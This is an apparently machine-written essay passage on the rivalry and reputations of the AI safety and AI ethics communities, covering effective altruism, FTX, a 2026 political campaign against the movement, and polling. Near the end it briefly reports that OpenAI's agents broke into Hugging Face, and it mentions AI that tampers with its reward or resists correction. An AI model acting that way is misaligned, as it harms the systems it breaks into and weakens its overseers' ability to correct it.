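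Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly concede this, acknowledging that they may underestimate the value of confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation or help companies look responsible. For instance, the protest against Project Maven got Google to drop a Pentagon contract, and a joint statement on responsible AI might not have done that.

These objections apply more to some kinds of cooperation than to others. Bender could not sign a call for a ban on superintelligence without accepting a premise she rejects, that superintelligence may be possible. But people could oppose the ten-year ban on state laws, or want auditors to see a company's records, without accepting any claim about superintelligence.

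### What made cooperation work?

Cooperation worked best when people had a specific text they could support or oppose for their own reasons. A specific text wasn't enough for SB 1047, which would have imposed expensive duties on powerful companies. The successes so far have come on easier tasks. SB 53 mostly required those companies to disclose things, and the campaign over state laws only had to stop a change.

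People whom both sides had reason to trust also helped. Bristow and colleagues call people "surprising validators" if they make one group understandable to another because they don't fit the expected pattern. Revanur, Raji and Mitchell could all play that part. But there are few such people, and they may lose their standing with their own side if an alliance goes badly.

The agreement over state laws could easily break down in the way Stix and Maas predicted. If Congress offered strict federal controls on the most advanced models in exchange for cancelling all state AI laws, someone who fears extinction might accept, because a national rule would cover every American lab. But an ethics researcher would lose Colorado's protection against discrimination and get nothing comparable in return.

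## How does being linked with either camp affect credibility and influence?

Links with effective altruism have helped people get research grants, jobs at AI companies and meetings with ministers. Since 2022 those links have also given opponents an easy way to dismiss the people who have them. AI ethics researchers have changed laws and won prizes, but many have lost their jobs at technology companies, and the United States government has been removing their vocabulary from its documents.

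### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried, a young billionaire who said he had got rich to give the money away, was good publicity for effective altruism until his exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. According to eNCA, the movement had grown steadily until 2022, and the collapse badly damaged it.

Most of the public never connected effective altruism with the collapse of FTX, because most people had not heard of the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* estimates that about 1 to 3 percent of Americans had really heard of it, and reports no dramatic rise in awareness between May 2022 and October 2023. In one survey after the collapse, 13 of the 233 respondents who had heard of the movement mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when describing it or recalling where they heard of it.

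*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that effective altruists' average satisfaction with their community, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed and had fallen to 6.77 a year later. The fall is small, and FTX may not explain it, since the dispute over Bostrom's email and a crisis at OpenAI happened in the same year.

That crisis began fifteen days after the verdict, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board said only that he "was not consistently candid" with it, and commentators looked for the real reason in the ties of two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, called the movement the directors' religion and blamed its misapplication. Writing from the ethics side in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, Helfrich said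 the lack of clarity had fuelled speculation about a clash of ideologies.

Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI after Sam Altman's dismissal, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had withheld information and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Neither account requires effective altruism to explain the dismissal. But the directors said so little at the time that many people remembered effective altruism as the reason.

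### The campaign of autumn 2026

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Trump told the head of the chip company Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over." He called the whole thing a hoax. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks also alleged that there was a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

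On 16 September, an account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump raising his fist, with a caption saying the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House had written it, though newspapers later called it a White House memo. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and claimed that they had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people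 who had built the movement's network. It also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but did not tie any of these directly to Dario Amodei.

Effective altruism was a convenient target. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that 70 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left, and that most were still young, white and male. She describes the attacks on the movement as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before Congress could legislate in response. The Trump administration itself argued that safety rules would make America fall behind China.

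Trump's opponents also criticized effective altruists. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Conservatives could therefore reject effective altruists for caring too much about foreigners and animals, and progressives could reject them for serving billionaires.

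### Stepping away and answering back

Anthropic's leaders had begun to distance themselves from effective altruism before the campaign. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps decide how its model Claude should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member.

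Such denials are difficult to assess because effective altruism has no formal membership. Rao, a critic with friends in the movement, thinks that arguing about membership is pointless. In *EA Safety* (2026), he instead describes an "EA formation", which includes everyone who has been shaped by the movement's ideas and methods and acts on them. This helps explain how the ideas can spread through companies whose leaders reject the label. It also means that nobody can leave the formation, since Rao could still count a person who sincerely rejects the movement.

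Defenders of effective altruism mostly responded by discussing topics other than AI. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), Peter Singer pointed out that donors had sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He added that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it, whereas Trump was extremely unpopular. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism admitted that some of the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". He saw the attention as a chance to explain them, and said that the movement was "on an up" after several difficult years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even though this meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

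Olvera blamed some of the trouble on a loud minority who say that AI will probably kill everyone. After many conversations, Olvera suspects that more of them privately believe the chance is smaller and express certainty to spur people into action. This is only an impression, but if it is right, they are damaging the whole field's credibility, because anyone who discovers the exaggeration will have reason to discount the next warning.

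### Influence on companies and governments

Effective altruists have nonetheless stayed in the AI industry, and Forlini writes that many have gravitated towards OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rao once considered the rationalists and effective altruists harmless, but now thinks they have too much power over how people understand AI's moral questions. He argues that they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, for example by saying 60 percent instead of 80, but bad at doubting the model itself.

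Governments took up the safety community's concerns in 2023. Helfrich thought the British government was "in the thrall of the doomers". She cited Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the "race to God-like AI" and was soon running the government's AI taskforce.

In the United States, the link to effective altruism caused trouble even for a highly qualified researcher. Paul Christiano had helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were threatening to resign if he joined its new AI Safety Institute, because they feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government appointed him the institute's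 head of AI safety the next month.

The safety camp's influence depended on who was in office. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. In June the Commerce Department changed the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

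### Ethics teams and "woke AI"

Technology companies had already been cutting or disbanding their AI ethics teams. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. The company cut it to seven in October 2022 and abolished it in March 2023. Elon Musk dismissed nearly all of Twitter's 17-person AI ethics team about a week after he bought the company. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

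These companies were also laying off thousands of other people, so the cuts to their ethics teams don't necessarily show hostility to ethics. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Twitter is the clearest case of ethics being a low priority, since Musk dismissed about half of all staff but almost everyone on the ethics team.

Some technology investors were openly hostile. In a manifesto that Helfrich quotes, Marc Andreessen listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas behind "a mass demoralisation campaign". He also listed "risk management", so he made little distinction between the two communities.

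In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. Many ethics researchers might have wanted government contracts to depend on whether an AI system is biased, but the order's definition of bias was nearly the opposite of theirs.

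The language of funding also changed. Early in 2025, staff at the National Science Foundation searched existing grants for words such as "women" and "bias". "Bias" is also a technical term in statistics, so a search for it can flag work on measurement error. In March, Wired reported that the AI Safety Institute had removed terms preferred by both communities from the skills it wanted from outside researchers: "AI safety" from the safety camp, and "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the ethics camp.

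Ethics researchers lost more influence than safety researchers. Someone who studies whether a model can help attack a power station can call the work security and continue, but someone who studies racial discrimination in lending cannot. The American institute still tested models for dangerous hacking abilities after it was renamed, while its British counterpart dropped bias from its work when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name.

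### Laws, audits and a prize

AI ethics has had a more lasting influence on law. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias every year. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned several practices that ethics researchers had criticised, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and using AI to read employees' emotions at work. IBM, whose program had done badly on darker-skinned women in Buolamwini and Gebru's tests, stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

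A law can have much less effect than its supporters expect. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in New York in 2024 and found that only 18 had published a bias audit. Employers can decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not always mean that an employer broke the law.

In 2026, less than six years after Google forced her out, Timnit Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the "alternative Nobel". Her dismissal ended her influence inside the company but probably made her more credible to people who distrust it, since nobody could say she was protecting her employer. Safety researchers also gain this kind of credibility when they resign in protest. Those who stay at Anthropic because they believe they can do the most good there have a harder time gaining it.

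### Does the extinction label narrow the field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public the idea that safety is only about extinction, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They also mention the field's association with effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, and a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" among researchers.

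One review of what AI safety research covers drew on a November 2023 search of two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. The search found 2,666 papers that mentioned AI or machine learning along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Following references from 11 influential works added 117. Removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use left 383.

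Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that misreads a photograph because some of its training examples were mislabelled. Other papers covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, hostile attacks and robots that learn by trying dangerous things. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a machine that tampers with its own reward or resists correction. This group included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that most of the field continues the ordinary work of making technology safe, as engineers do for aircraft.

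This picture partly reflects the review's search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search was bound to find many papers on noisy data. Like the same researchers' later comparison of the two fields, the review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people discuss extinction far more. The review is good evidence that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show whether talk of extinction drives anyone away, because it covers only papers and includes no interviews with people who avoided or left the field.

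There are some signs that labels affect who works on what. Donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction fund many of the jobs in AI safety, so a graduate who wants to study an AI system's hidden goals has more places to apply than one who wants to study how software affects warehouse workers. The style expected on LessWrong and some reviewers' dislike of papers about power may also put people off.

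Researchers can get around such obstacles by relabeling their work. Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to patients who write in African American English. She could present the test as fairness at FAccT, as robustness at a machine-learning conference, or as safety to a donor who worries about unreliable models. The test would be the same, but each label would bring her different reviewers and colleagues, and probably different advice about what to study next, so her choice of label could change her research over a few years.

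### What the polls can tell us

If the administration hoped to reassure Americans about AI, it had little success. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That total comprises 17 percent who thought it "almost certain" that AI could do so, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Among Trump's voters, 60 percent saw at least a moderate risk, as did 70 percent of Kamala Harris's. About half of respondents thought that AI executives who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 percent saw the warnings as marketing.

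The 63 percent cannot show that anti-AI feeling had grown since the campaign began, although Forlini cites it as a sign of that. The pollsters did their interviews between 13 and 15 September, when the campaign was only starting, and one poll can't show growth without earlier results for the same question.

Later polls also found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Independent safety standards for AI companies had 86 percent support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64 percent held that view and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten wanted the government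 to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Most Americans evidently do not see the two communities' concerns as competing.

The attacks may still have affected Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. That 24-point gap is much wider than the 10-point gap in the *Politico* poll a few days earlier. But *Politico*'s pollsters grouped people by how they had voted and asked about the destruction of humanity, while YouGov grouped them by party and asked about AI's risks in general. To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would have to ask similar groups the same question before and after it.

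### What people think of the name

In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, 12 percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1 or 2 percent could explain what effective altruism was when asked.

Of that small group, 65 to 70 percent had a positive view of the movement and 20 to 28 percent a negative one. Under the stricter test of awareness, people who also knew about FTX rated the movement lower, at 4.4 on average compared with 5.6. This is the most direct evidence that the scandal hurt the movement's reputation, but it is weak because the group is only about 56 to 112 people (1 to 2 percent of 5,600), and those who know about FTX may differ from the others in many ways, such as how closely they follow business news.

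Among people who had not heard of the movement, 67 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans liked a short description of it, and only 10 percent of Republicans disliked it. The Pentagon's campaign came more than a year later, so these numbers may be badly out of date.

Rethink Priorities has also run small experiments on how the public reacts to different labels. In one, about 2,100 Americans saw a term such as "longtermism", a description of the idea without the term, or both. Longtermism did worse than the other ideas in every version, which suggests that people disliked the idea as well as the word. In another, about 1,200 Britons liked AI safety slightly more than effective altruism and far more than longtermism. Users of a prediction website bet on six of the results and got four wrong, so guesses about which labels the public likes are not very reliable.

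The researchers at Rethink Priorities belong to the effective altruism movement, and the movement's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, has an interest in their findings. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for experiments on branding. Rethink Priorities did publish results that longtermists would not welcome, and it warned readers not to rely on the pilot studies until it had repeated them with larger samples.

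### Does a label change how people receive a claim?

The claim that an association with either community reduces its members' credibility rests mostly on anecdotes, like the threatened resignations over Christiano. No experiment appears to have tested it. Because people can like a group's name without believing what the group says, an experiment would need to measure belief directly. Everyone could read the same report about AI agents breaking into a company. A third of the readers, chosen at random, would be told that effective altruists had paid for the report, another third that an AI ethics institute had written it, and the rest nothing about its authors. Any difference in belief would then come from the label.

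Experiments on other labels give mixed results. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a proposal for either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. Liberal students supported even the harsh programme when told that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported the generous one when told that Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the proposal on its content.

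Research on authorship labels is a more distant comparison. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people judged comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. They trusted comments labelled as written by AI alone about half a point less than those labelled as written by a human with AI, and experience with AI did not protect them from this kind of bias. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that arguments about public policy were just as persuasive when readers knew that an AI had written them. A label can apparently lower trust in a text without making it less persuasive.

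A party label probably influences people more than either of these, because they use it to judge which side they are supposed to be on. Before September 2026, most Americans did not associate effective altruism with a party. If the campaign turned it into a party label, Republicans may start rejecting safety proposals that they would have accepted a year earlier. In the middle of that month, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, which suggests that this shift had not happened by then.

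### Who said it, and is it true?

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) traces the connections of people who supported an open letter by about 1,300 employees of AI companies. One supporter had held an account on an effective altruism forum since 2015, spoken at one of the movement's conferences and worked for a charity that received money from FTX. Another had donated to a political committee that gets most of its funding, indirectly, from Anthropic. Readers have a right to know about these connections, particularly when a campaign seeks to change the law. But the connections are not evidence about whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI admits, or whether slowing AI development would make another attack less likely.

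Singer's reply to the Pentagon has the same flaw in reverse, because effective altruism could be more popular than Trump and still be wrong about AI.

A speaker's affiliation helps in deciding how much weight to give an unchecked claim. Suppose 20 out of every 100 new AI models have a dangerous flaw. An alarmist evaluator warns about 95 percent of the flawed models but also 60 percent of the sound ones. That makes 19 correct warnings and 48 false ones, so a model she warns about has a 28 percent chance of being dangerous. A more careful evaluator also warns about 95 percent of the flawed models but only 10 percent of the sound ones, so 19 of his 27 warnings, or 70 percent, are correct. It is reasonable to take the alarmist less seriously, but her warning still raises the probability of a dangerous flaw from 20 to 28 percent, so it is never a reason to think the model is safe.

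Affiliation matters much less once other people can check the claim. In 2019 NIST, which belongs to neither community, tested 189 face-recognition programs. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Someone who thought Buolamwini and Gebru were activists with an agenda could read the government's figures instead. Jeff Dean had an obvious interest in discrediting "Stochastic Parrots", but his team's lower estimate of carbon emissions depended on calculations that anyone could repeat.

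Warnings of extinction are much harder to check in this way. Most listeners can't assess the arguments for themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the forecaster, and a scandal like FTX gives them a reason not to.
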